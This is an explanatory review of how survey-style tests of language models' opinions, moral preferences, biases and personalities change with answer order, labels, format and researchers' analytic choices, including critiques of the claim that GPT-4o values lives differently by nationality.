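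Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they ran a limited set of experiments and that models may have stable or steerable preferences in some circumstances. They do not claim to have shown that tests of cultural alignment are fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and have others try to overturn the results. They tried to overturn one published claim themselves, that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality, by retesting it with a neutral option.

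### Balancing the order

Researchers can address at least one of these problems with little effort. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* gave Phi-3-mini ten personas and 193 questions, and found that reversing the answer scale moved the model's average answer by about 0.20 on a 0–1 scale. The shift was similar for every persona. The table shows five of the personas, with all answers converted back to the original scale.

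| Persona | Original order | Reversed order | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Conservative | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| German | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| American | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

With the scale in its original order, no two of these personas differ by more than 0.04, about a fifth of the effect of reversing it. A researcher who used one order for liberals and the other for conservatives would find a large political divide, caused almost entirely by the order. These are averages over many subjects, though, and can hide larger differences on single questions.

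The model favoured options near the end of the list, so the researchers collected 500 answers to each question, half in each order, and averaged them. This largely cancels out the preference, and is the adjusted response from the earlier survey studies.

The effect of answer order doesn't cancel out in the spread of the answers. If half of a group's answers centre on 0.48 and the other half on 0.26, the combined answers vary more than either half. This adds a variance of about half the gap squared, or $0.11^2 = 0.012$, while the total variance of the persona answers was about 0.075. Roughly a sixth of the apparent diversity of opinion may therefore come from the answer order. Even with that addition, the personas varied less than real people.

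Balancing also didn't make the model's opinions relate to one another as people's do. The researchers calculated how strongly each pair of questions was related across the ten groups, first for people and then for the model. They then compared the two sets of relations on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. Two random halves of the human data scored 0.999 against each other, but the model with personas scored only 0.158 against the human data.

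Versions of the same model given extra training on posts from Reddit forums for each group, such as one for questions to Germans, came closer than the personas to the human answers on individual questions. But the relations between their answers to different questions matched the human pattern even less well, at 0.090. Which method appears more representative therefore depends on whether a researcher checks individual answers or the relations between them.

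## Do language models value some human lives above others?

Khan and colleagues tried to overturn a published claim about how language models value human lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. The researchers, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, presented these rankings as part of a broader finding that language models develop coherent values of their own as they get larger.

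*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a post by Arctotherium that uses a similar method, gives the full order for GPT-4o, from most to least valued: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. One Nigerian life counts for roughly 20 American ones. Given the ten-to-one rate for Japan, the first six countries lie within a factor of about two, and most of the spread is between Japan and the United States.

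Mazeika and colleagues calculated these rates, which GPT-4o never stated, from its answers to many simpler questions. They say the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright.

### From choices to utilities

Each prompt described two outcomes as observations about the world and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers collected ten answers for each order of the outcomes and treated the share of the 20 answers that favoured an outcome as the probability that the model prefers it.

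They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model prefers it. In the kind of model they used, called Thurstonian, the utility of an outcome $x$ varies from one occasion to the next around an average $\mu_x$, with variance $\sigma_x^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, the researchers first measure how far apart the two averages are, in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

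The probability of choosing $x$ is then $\Phi(d)$, where $d$ is this distance and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, if two outcomes have averages of 1.0 and 0.3 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first with probability $\Phi(0.7)$, or 76% of the time. A program adjusts the averages and variances to fit these predictions to the observed choices as closely as possible.

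Mazeika and colleagues tested the method on 500 varied outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. In the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, they report that the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random.

That is good evidence that GPT-4o's choices are not random, but weaker evidence about how it values lives in different countries, because many of the 500 outcomes are easy to rank. A model that always prefers less poverty to an asteroid strike may still have no consistent preference between a patient in France and one in Germany.

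### From utilities to exchange rates

To compare countries, the researchers varied the number of lives, $N$, and fitted a curve for each country $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

The slope $a_X$ measures how much the number of lives matters, and $b_X$ is the utility of a single life. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. The researchers dropped any case where the curve fit poorly.

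Here is an exchange rate worked out with invented parameters. For country P, $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 1.0, while for country Q, $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.3. Ten lives in P have a utility of 0.5 × 2.30 + 1.0 = 2.15. To find how many lives in Q are worth the same, we solve

$$0.5 \ln N + 0.3 = 2.15$$

which gives $\ln N = 3.70$ and $N \approx 41$. One life in P is therefore worth about 4.1 lives in Q. When the two slopes are equal, the calculation simplifies to

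$$\text{exchange rate} = e^{(b_P - b_Q)/a}$$

The rate depends on the gap between the countries divided by the slope, so a high rate can mean either that nationality matters a lot or that the number of lives matters little. In the table, the gap stays at 0.7 and only the slope changes.

| Slope $a$ (invented) | Lives in Q worth one life in P | Chance of choosing P when the numbers are equal |
|---|---|---|
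| 1.0 | 2.0 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 76% |

In the last row, a model that picks country P about three times out of four has a rate of ten to one, though its preference between the two countries is the same as in the first row. A headline figure of ten American lives for one Japanese life could therefore come from a mild preference in a model whose choices depend little on how many people are saved, rather than from an extreme view of Americans.

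If the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the number of lives. Raising Q's slope to 0.6 makes one life in P worth 3.2 lives in Q, but 1,000 lives in P worth only about 1,015 in Q. Mazeika and colleagues combine the comparisons in both directions but don't state the number of lives at which they calculate the rate.

### When "no preference" is an option

Khan and colleagues suspected that the ranking depended on the forced choice. They took the 11 countries from the original study and had GPT-4o compare every pair in both orders, three times, at the original temperature of 1.0. On a five-point scale with a neutral middle, GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time for all 55 pairs, so every country scored 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a four-point scale without the middle option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others.

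In the retest, Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings for each country instead of fitting utilities, so they have no exchange rate to compare with the original ten to one. They say they reproduced the general finding of unequal values but not the original order of countries.

A neutral answer may hide a weak preference rather than disprove it. Mazeika and colleagues could reply that they expected a denial, because companies train chatbots to give acceptable answers and "all lives are equal" is the most acceptable answer here. GPT-4o's perfect record also looks more like a rule about nationality than like 55 separate judgements that two countries are close in value. A prejudiced person might follow the same rule in public and break it when forced to choose quickly.

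The neutral answers are harder to explain as a weak preference. If GPT-4o values one Nigerian life as much as 20 American ones, then nationality changes the utility as much as multiplying the number of lives by 20 does. A model that considers this difference too small to mention should also have no preference between saving one person and saving 20 people from the same country. This would be easy to test, though Khan and colleagues don't describe such a comparison. If GPT-4o chose to save the 20, we could rule out that it gives neutral answers only because the differences are small. The remaining explanations would be that GPT-4o conceals a preference or that the two formats produce different answers.

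GPT-4o probably preferred the smaller group in some comparisons, and the lack of a neutral option doesn't explain why. If the model valued all lives equally and the forced choice only made it break ties, nationality would matter only when the numbers were equal, and GPT-4o would always save ten Americans over one Japanese person. An exchange rate of ten would then be very unlikely, unless the numbers of lives in the test were very far apart or the fitting went wrong.

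The neutral-option test therefore shows that GPT-4o's lean depends on the question format, not that it has no lean. This weakens the case for calling the lean a value. The lean could still matter in practice if someone built a system that had to choose between patients and could not abstain.

### Good news or a rescue?

The number of lives may have mattered so little because of how the question was worded. In a public exchange with Mazeika, a critic who had rerun the paper's code pointed out that the prompt asks which of two observations implies a better world, rather than whom to save. That is closer to asking which piece of news the model would prefer.

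The critic gave the example of malaria. News that someone in Nigeria survived it is plainly good, because the disease is common there and the survival is the surprising part. News that someone in the United States survived it is more ambiguous, because it also means that an American caught malaria, and perhaps that there is an outbreak. A person could prefer the Nigerian news without thinking that a Nigerian's life is worth more.

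This reading could also distort the slope. News that 1,000 people were saved implies that at least 1,000 were ill, so a larger number is partly bad news. If that lowers $a$, it raises every exchange rate, including rates between countries that the model treats almost alike.

The critic reported that the gaps between countries became much smaller when the prompt made clear that only one of the two outcomes could happen. This was an informal rerun, not a published study. But it is the most relevant change anyone made to the test, because the reworded question is the one most readers thought GPT-4o had answered.

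Mazeika replied that the prompts deliberately asked about states of the world, relative to an assumed starting point, and that the two outcomes were not meant to exclude each other. He thought it fair to say the models valued lives in one country above lives in another, but accepted that others might disagree. He also argued that the malaria example doesn't apply, because the experiment used "terminal illness", which exists everywhere. To check whether differences in healthcare were affecting the answers, his team had added that the patients "would otherwise die", and the utilities hardly changed. He thought those words made it clear enough that the outcomes were alternatives.

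The critic replied that, judging by the released code, the published chart came from the version without the added words. The point about terminal illness is also less decisive than it seems, because although people fall terminally ill in every country, a recovery may be bigger news where hospitals are worse. Mazeika's team added the words out of much the same concern.

The NeurIPS version partly acknowledges the problem. In the limitations section, Mazeika and colleagues write that each model may assume a different starting point, so a model that assumes cancer has already been cured may assign little value to news of a cure. They treat this as a difficulty in comparing models and report little distortion in practice. But it can also affect the results for a single model if that model assumes different conditions in Nigeria and the United States. The NeurIPS version moves the exchange rates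 to an appendix but makes the same claim about American, Chinese and Pakistani lives.

### Does picking "A" mean indifference?

Mazeika also argued that the method handles the option-order effects that had undermined earlier tests. GPT-4o sometimes chose "A" whichever outcome was listed there. Averaging over both orders counts such answers as an even split. He argued that this is correct because always picking the same letter in a forced choice indicates indifference between the outcomes.

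In an example from the NeurIPS version, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It took the money in both orders when the sum was raised to $10,000, and took the car when it was lowered to $1,000. So the preference for "A" appeared only when the two options were close in value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did something similar with "B".

Across many models, averaging over the two orders also made the utilities better at predicting choices. Mazeika and colleagues count this as strong evidence that the habit expresses indifference, but averaging would improve the predictions whatever caused the habit, because it removes an influence unrelated to the outcomes. The car example is more convincing, but a slight bias towards "A" could also explain it without any strategy, since such a bias would decide close cases but not override a clear preference.

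The cause hardly matters for the exchange rates. If GPT-4o had been indifferent between countries under the original prompt, it could have picked "A" in both orders, and averaging the answers would have given rates near one. This weakens Khan and colleagues' explanation, because the forced choice allowed a neutral response that GPT-4o seems not to have used consistently for countries.

### Stable utilities and unstable rates

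The NeurIPS version also reports how much the utilities changed when the prompts were varied. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions after long stretches of software code. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities were highly correlated across these variations.

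These checks provide little evidence about exchange rates, because the researchers don't report the rates for the altered prompts. The utilities can also stay highly correlated even if the rates change a lot. As an invented example, suppose the outcomes combine several countries with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 lives, the slope is 0.5, and the countries' values of $b$ have a standard deviation of 0.35. If a new wording removed every difference between countries, the old and new utilities would still have a correlation of about 0.96, because most of the variation comes from the number of lives.

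Converting the utilities into exchange rates also magnifies their errors. The critic found that the fitted utilities sometimes ranked a smaller sum of money above a larger one, such as $600,000 above $800,000. Mazeika answered that some noise is normal because the method tests only a sample of pairs, and that testing every pair often puts the sums in the right order. This is a reasonable defence of the overall ranking, but with a slope of 0.3, an error of 0.2 in the gap between two countries' utilities changes their exchange rate by a factor of 1.9.

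The two also disagreed about how repeatable the answers were. The critic sent GPT-4o mini the same choice between money and a human life several times. Sometimes the model chose the money with a probability of about 60%, and sometimes it chose the life with a probability of about 90%. Mazeika found a probability of more than 95% for the life and said that his team got nearly identical exchange rates when they reran whole experiments. Both reports can be true, since an average over thousands of answers can be steady even when single answers vary. Still, as with the 100 runs by Motoki's team, rerunning one prompt measures only the random variation in its answers.

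Mazeika's most important statement was that the exchange rates came much closer to one when models wrote out their reasoning before answering. He compared answers given without and with reasoning to people's fast and slow thinking. He also agreed with the critic that a model has no single utility function, because how highly it rates an outcome depends on how much computation it can use. He said the team would soon add the reasoning results to the paper, but the NeurIPS version doesn't contain them.

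This concession greatly weakens the claim about lives. *Utility Engineering* describes the exchange rates as "deeply ingrained biases", but a bias isn't very deeply ingrained if a few sentences of reasoning remove most of it. Quick answers arguably matter too, because developers often use models without letting them reason. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that GPT-4o, when it had to answer at once with a single letter, favoured news of lives saved in some countries over others.

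### Self-driving cars and the Moral Machine

Earlier research asked models to choose between lives more directly. In the Moral Machine experiment, Awad and colleagues asked people what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone will die whichever way it goes. People tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

Takemoto wrote a program that generates moral dilemmas about whom to spare and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 7B Chat. Each prompt described two cases and asked for "Case 1" or "Case 2". *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reports that he found most of the models agreed with people about sparing humans and larger groups. All except Llama 2 preferred to spare less fit people, whereas people prefer to spare fitter ones. He also concluded that the models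 made more uncompromising decisions than people did.

The score for each preference is the difference between two probabilities. For example, if a model spared the larger group 70% of the time and the smaller group 30% of the time, its preference for sparing more people would score +0.4. The study scored nine such preferences, including ones about age, sex, social status and whether the pedestrians were obeying the law.

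Oh and Demberg repeated Takemoto's test on Llama 2 with 50,000 dilemmas and got virtually the same results. They then changed the labels on the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and almost every preference reversed. The model had seemed to favour larger groups, older people, men and people of high status, and now it seemed to favour the opposite.

With the new labels, Llama 2 nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. In a balanced test, always choosing the second option would produce scores of zero, so Oh and Demberg looked for a flaw in the dilemmas. They found that the program had not distributed the groups evenly. For example, Case 1 favoured the larger group in 6,256 of 8,342 dilemmas (75%). The same was true of older people, men, physically fit people, people of high status and pets.

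A model that always chose the first case would therefore score 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50 for sparing larger groups, and one that always chose the second would score −0.50. This explains the reversal, but it explains less of Takemoto's original result, because Llama 2 chose "Case 1" in only 53% of its valid answers in the repetition. If Llama 2 had chosen it at that rate regardless of the content, it would have scored 0.5 × (0.53 − 0.47) = +0.03, so any larger preference must have another cause.

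Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of dilemmas and tested eight models. Two versions of the small model OLMo chose "Case 2" at least 95% of the time and showed almost no preference on many of the nine scores. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B had more consistent preferences, but these often differed substantially from what Takemoto had reported.

The researchers then made small changes to the prompt for four open models. The table shows how often a model changed its decision about the same dilemma.

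| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| "Case 2" listed before "Case 1" | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| The two scenarios exchanged | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Double bars between sections | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |
| Instruction turned into a question | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |

Random choices between two options would differ half the time, so Llama 2 was often no more consistent than chance. Mistral mostly chose by position, keeping its decision when the labels moved but usually changing it when the scenarios moved. Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent, and some of its changes may be random because the researchers set the temperature to 0.6 instead of zero.

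Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. Their evidence supports this well for Llama 2, but the conclusion is too broad for the larger models. They ran the altered prompts only on open models, so we don't know whether GPT-4's preferences would have held up, and about four fifths of Llama 3.1 70B's decisions stayed the same when they swapped the order of the scenarios.

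They also gave the models choices that involve no dilemma, and the answers stayed highly accurate when the prompt changed. The instability is therefore worst where considerations conflict. This is also a reason to be careful with the 92% accuracy of GPT-4o's fitted utilities, since a model can be consistent about hundreds of easy comparisons and still change its choice between two groups of people when a label or the wording changes.

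## Would the models' written answers or behaviour have given the same results?

GPT-4o's ranking of human lives came from single-letter answers, and Mazeika said the differences shrank when models wrote out their reasoning first. Many other claims about models' opinions rest on single-letter answers, and in some studies the model wrote no answer at all. Santurkar and colleagues, for instance, used first-token probabilities instead.

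### One question, two answers

One Pew question asks whether the respondent has a favorable or unfavorable opinion of the European Union. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) put this question to a group of chatbots in *My Answer is C*. One replied that it didn't have personal opinions and offered to look for information instead. Its reply began with the word "I". The table uses invented probabilities to show how a researcher could still get an opinion out of this model.

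| First token of the reply | Probability (invented) | Share after keeping only the four opinions |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.900 | – |
| Other words | 0.040 | – |
| A (very unfavorable) | 0.005 | 9% |
| B (very favorable) | 0.010 | 18% |
| C (somewhat favorable) | 0.030 | 55% |
| D (refused) | 0.005 | – |
| E (somewhat unfavorable) | 0.010 | 18% |

A researcher who keeps only the four opinions and rescales them to 100% will report that the model is 73% favorable towards the European Union, even though its written reply is a refusal.

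The two readings can differ even when the model answers. Another reply in the same paper starts with "Sure!" and names its option at the end of the sentence. Here the letter probabilities describe how the model would answer if it began with a letter, which it was unlikely to do. Part of the probability of "A" may also come from sentences that start with the word "A", such as "A cautious answer".

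*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured an extreme case in a newer model, Qwen3-4B. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, allowing only the answers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The model started by answering the quoted question, giving almost all its probability to "A" and about five trillionths in total to the five allowed numbers. Rescaling those five probabilities to sum to one still produces a normal-looking forecast.

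Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts scored 0.49 at predicting which questions a reader would answer correctly, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the score rose to 0.62.

The rescaled numbers can still be informative when the total probability is tiny. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" together typically had less than a ten-millionth of the probability, yet comparing the two predicted whether the model's own answers were correct, with scores of 0.66 and 0.86 on two sets of questions. A low total is a reason to check the rescaled numbers against the written replies, which may agree with them.

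### How often the readings disagree

Wang and colleagues used 414 of the Pew questions that Santurkar's team had collected, leaving out those about personal circumstances. They asked six chatbots each question with the options in ten orders. A program trained on hand-labelled replies matched each written answer to an option with 99% accuracy. Unlike Santurkar's team, they counted "Refused" as a possible answer in both readings.

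For Llama 2 Chat, the first-token answer differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases with the 7-billion-parameter version and 13.3% with the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals account for some of these mismatches, since the smallest version refused about half the questions in writing and the largest refused fewer than 10%. But the two answers also differed on many questions that the models did not refuse. Santurkar and colleagues had reported few refusals, which may also be correct, since they tested models from other companies.

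Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement for five of the six but didn't remove it. Showing them a sample question with "Answer: C" increased it for most. With that example, Llama 2 70B's most likely letter was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the single-letter instruction. The researchers had shuffled the options, so "C" had no fixed meaning, and the model was mostly copying the example. Its written answers were spread more evenly.

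### Which reading is steadier?

Disagreement alone doesn't show which reading is better. In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, which has right and wrong answers. They also used entropy, in bits, to measure how much a model's answer changed when they shuffled the options. A model that gives a different answer a quarter of the time scores 0.81, and one that splits its answers evenly between two options scores 1.

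| Model | Readings disagree | Correct by first token | Correct in writing | Entropy by first token | Entropy in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

For models whose first-token probabilities and written answers often differed, the written answers were steadier and more often correct. Mistral usually began its reply with the letter of its chosen answer, so the choice of method made little difference. The researchers also tried correcting the first-token probabilities by estimating a model's preference for each letter and removing it. For the two models whose results differed more than half the time, the written answers still showed less preference for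 particular letters than the corrected probabilities.

Next, they added the options "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know". For the Llama 2 and Gemma models, this changed the first-token answer on up to 70% of questions, but it changed the written answer on far fewer. For Mistral, both kinds of answer changed on about a quarter of questions.

Written answers were steadier partly because models refused questions. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions on moral scenarios, which counts as perfect consistency. Refusals don't seem to be the whole explanation, however. In the earlier opinion survey, Llama 2 70B refused few questions, but with the loosest instruction its answers were still steadier in writing (entropy 0.43) than by first token (0.62). This advantage nearly disappeared with the strict instruction (0.52 and 0.54), and Mixtral was steadier by first token throughout.

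This objection matters most for studies that inferred chatbots' opinions from the probabilities of answer letters. It is weaker against the findings about base models, such as their bias towards option A and their evenly spread answers, because those models don't reliably follow instructions and what they write is often hard to interpret as an answer. The written stances that Röttger and colleagues collected also changed with the wording of the prompt, so using written answers doesn't remove the prompt's effect.

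### When the format reverses the ranking

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested whether the format also changes which model looks most biased. It used 360 questions from BBQ, a set of short scenarios for detecting stereotypes. Half of the questions can't be answered from the scenario, so the right response is to say so. Three small models answered each question by multiple choice, by rating a statement on a Likert scale, and in their own words. Another model sorted the written answers.

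In one scenario, a girl finds her math class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing. When asked who is bad at math, Gemma 3 12B chose "Undetermined" in multiple choice but answered "The boy" in writing. When asked to rate the statement that the boy is bad at math, it strongly disagreed.

For scenarios without enough information, the bias score is

$$(1-u)(2s-1)$$

where $u$ is the share of answers that correctly name nobody and $s$ is the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype. If a model names someone 40% of the time, and 70% of those answers fit the stereotype (invented numbers), its score is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%. The table shows the scores for these scenarios and how often each model named someone.

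| Model | Bias, multiple choice | Bias, Likert scale | Bias, written | Named someone, multiple choice | Named someone, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 16.4% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 36.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 2.5% | 7.9% | 49.9% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.8% | −0.1% | 9.2% | 21.0% | 33.7% |

Mistral was the most biased model in multiple choice and the least biased in writing, while Gemma's ranking moved in the opposite direction. Mistral was only slightly more biased than Llama in multiple choice, but its drop to last place in writing was not small.

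The formula also shows that Mistral improved in writing because it almost stopped naming anyone. When it did name someone, about 78% of its answers fit the stereotype, compared with about 72% in multiple choice, although the writing figure rests on only around 90 answers. Gemma named people more often in writing, but a smaller share of those answers fit the stereotype.

The low Likert scores are hard to interpret because strong ratings in opposite directions cancelled out. About a quarter of Gemma's ratings leaned strongly towards the stereotype, even though its average was near zero. Some of those ratings may have been sensible. If the scenario doesn't say whether the boy or the girl is bad at math, a model that strongly disagrees with both claims for that reason gets one extreme score in each direction.

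Merzlyakova and colleagues also compared the models with the American public on 158 of the Pew questions, all related to gender. Of the three models, Mistral was closest to the public in multiple choice and furthest on the Likert scale, while Gemma was the reverse. Each model was closer to the public on the Likert scale than in any other format, partly because of the method. The researchers turned separate ratings of the options into a distribution, so a model that rates every option the same gets an even distribution, which can look like agreement with a divided public.

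They caution that the reversals do not make gender bias a measurement artefact, and argue that each format captures a different part of it. Mistral's results support this view, because the stereotype still appeared when the model gave a definite answer. However, their study covers only small models, and the program that sorted the written answers sometimes recorded "nobody can tell" too readily, which would make those answers look less biased than they were.

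### Do models act as they describe themselves?

A written answer to a questionnaire is still a self-description. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave the Big Five Inventory and a self-control questionnaire to 12 models trained to follow instructions, then tested the models' behaviour. In a card game that measures willingness to take risks, the models chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. Other tasks measured whether they associated social groups with good or bad words, whether their confidence matched their accuracy, and whether they changed their answer to a moral dilemma after hearing that the user disagreed.

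Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models matched the expected direction somewhat more often, in 64% of links for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen's figure was clearly above chance.

This is weaker evidence against a personality than it appears, because the researchers analysed each model separately and relied on differences between its own runs, whereas studies of people compare different people. A model with a perfectly stable personality would get the same trait scores every time, so the analysis couldn't find a link between its scores and its behaviour, even if the model acted closely on its traits. Testing whether more extraverted models take more risks would require comparing models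 with each other, and 12 is a small number for that.

The study's other experiment avoids this problem by changing the trait on purpose. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models scored much higher for agreeableness on questionnaires but didn't become detectably more likely to give in to a user who disagreed with them. In Lee and colleagues' test, however, such instructions usually changed which advice the models chose, so personas can affect more than self-descriptions. Whether models give in on moral dilemmas may also depend more on training against flattery than on anything a personality test measures.

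### Political scores and judgements of the news

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) compared 26 models in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave the models the Political Compass Test (PCT) and two other political tests, then had them rate 1,063 news articles from far left to far right. They compared these ratings with labels from Ground News, a website that combines three organisations' assessments of news outlets. On the PCT, 25 of the 26 models scored as libertarian left.

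The test scores did not significantly predict the models' errors. A model's economic score on the PCT had almost no relation to how badly it misjudged right-leaning articles (p = 0.855). The result closest to significance was that more culturally progressive models had a smaller gap between their errors on far-right and far-left articles (p = 0.066). If real, it would count against the idea that progressive models are worse at recognising the far right. But it is fragile, because the published counts imply that each model rated only three far-left articles.

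Unstable test scores probably don't explain the lack of a link. When the researchers gave seven models the PCT with the ten opening questions from Röttger and colleagues, differences between models accounted for 97% of the variation in economic scores, and the wording of the opening question accounted for less than 1%.

The small number of models is a bigger problem. With 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant at the usual level, and a true correlation of 0.3 would pass that threshold only about a third of the time. All 26 models also averaged left of centre on the economic axis, from −6.5 to −0.4, which makes a relationship harder to detect. The study can't rule out a modest link, and it doesn't show how economically right-wing models would have rated the same articles.

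A model might also hold left-wing opinions and still label articles accurately, just as a left-wing political scientist can recognise a conservative newspaper. The labels describe whole outlets, so a model that recognises an outlet's style could do well without judging the article's politics. Sakhawat and colleagues suggest that questionnaires and news ratings may reflect different aspects of how a model works. That fits their results, but a slant is more likely to appear when the model has to recommend something. The Swiss referenda came closer to testing this, and there too the models' votes were less left-wing than their questionnaire answers.

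## How far did researchers' own choices decide the published results?

In most of the tests described so far, the result changed when the setup was varied in a way that researchers could have defended. Psychologists had this problem in studies of people long before anyone gave a questionnaire to a chatbot. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, traced it to what they called researcher degrees of freedom.

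A single planned comparison of two groups that don't differ will still give a significant result by the usual standard (p < 0.05) 5% of the time. Simmons and colleagues simulated what happens when a researcher can keep whichever analysis gives a significant result. With two outcome measures, the rate of false findings rose to 9.5%. When the researcher could also collect ten more observations per group, control for gender and drop one of three conditions, the rate reached 60.7%.

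The researchers also ran a real experiment in which 20 students each listened to one of two songs. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger, by birth date, than those who heard an instrumental piece (p = 0.040). A song can't change anyone's age, but the researchers had reported their data truthfully and used ordinary statistics.

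Researchers' choices can decide a result without anyone being dishonest. Simmons and colleagues blame unclear rules combined with the wish for a significant result. In about 30 psychology articles they reviewed, the cut-off for discarding reaction times as "too fast" ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and none of those cut-offs is necessarily wrong.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a researcher's choices can affect the result even when they run only one analysis. The researcher looks at the data and chooses the analysis that seems sensible, but would have chosen another if the data had looked different. A letter in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, cites their example of a study comparing the mathematical skills of different parties' supporters. An effect found only among men or only among women would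 have counted as a finding.

In the human studies, a false finding comes from luck in who took part, so a new sample often exposes it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a large project that repeated published psychology studies, in which 97% of the originals had significant results but only 36% of the repetitions did. With a language model, a researcher can remove most of the luck by asking again, but a misleading result caused by the prompt will recur every time. Oh and Demberg, for example, could repeat Takemoto's results for Llama 2 almost exactly, although those results depended on the option labels. A successful repetition is therefore weaker evidence with language models than in psychology, and the 60.7% figure doesn't apply to them.

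Picking among prompts can still distort a score considerably. GPT-3.5-Turbo's extraversion score had a standard deviation of 0.4 across Huang and colleagues' settings. If scores like these are normally distributed, the highest score from 15 randomly chosen settings should be about 1.74 standard deviations above the average, or 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

### How to build and read a specification curve

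In a multiverse analysis, a researcher runs the alternative analyses instead of choosing one. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, credit the name to Steegen and colleagues, who in 2016 proposed repeating an analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices would produce. Other researchers have since extended the idea to the other stages of a study. Researchers often display the results as a specification curve, which Simonsohn and colleagues described in 2020.

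To build a specification curve, a researcher lists the choices and the defensible options for each, removes invalid or redundant combinations, and runs the rest. The upper part of the graph shows the results from lowest to highest. The lower part has a row for every option, with a mark under each result that used it. The table below is a small specification curve turned on its side. Its scores are invented and represent results on a political test where negative numbers mean left.

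| Score (invented) | Wording | Option order | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.5 | First | Reversed | P |
| −3.5 | First | Standard | P |
| −3.5 | First | Reversed | Q |
| −2.5 | First | Standard | Q |
| −2.5 | Second | Reversed | P |
| −1.5 | Second | Standard | P |
| +0.5 | Second | Reversed | Q |
| +1.5 | Second | Standard | Q |

Six of the eight scores are on the left. The other two both come from giving model Q the second wording, so neither the wording nor the model determines the side by itself. Reversing the options moves every score by one point but never across the middle.

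In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with competing perspectives analysed survey data on immigration and welfare in 4,392 ways. Some estimated effects were positive and others negative, and no single analytical choice fully separated the two groups.

A measure called eta squared ($\eta^2$) gives the share of the variation in results that goes with one choice. If $\bar y$ is the average of all results, $\bar y_g$ the average under option $g$, and $n_g$ the number of results with that option, then

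$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar y_g - \bar y)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

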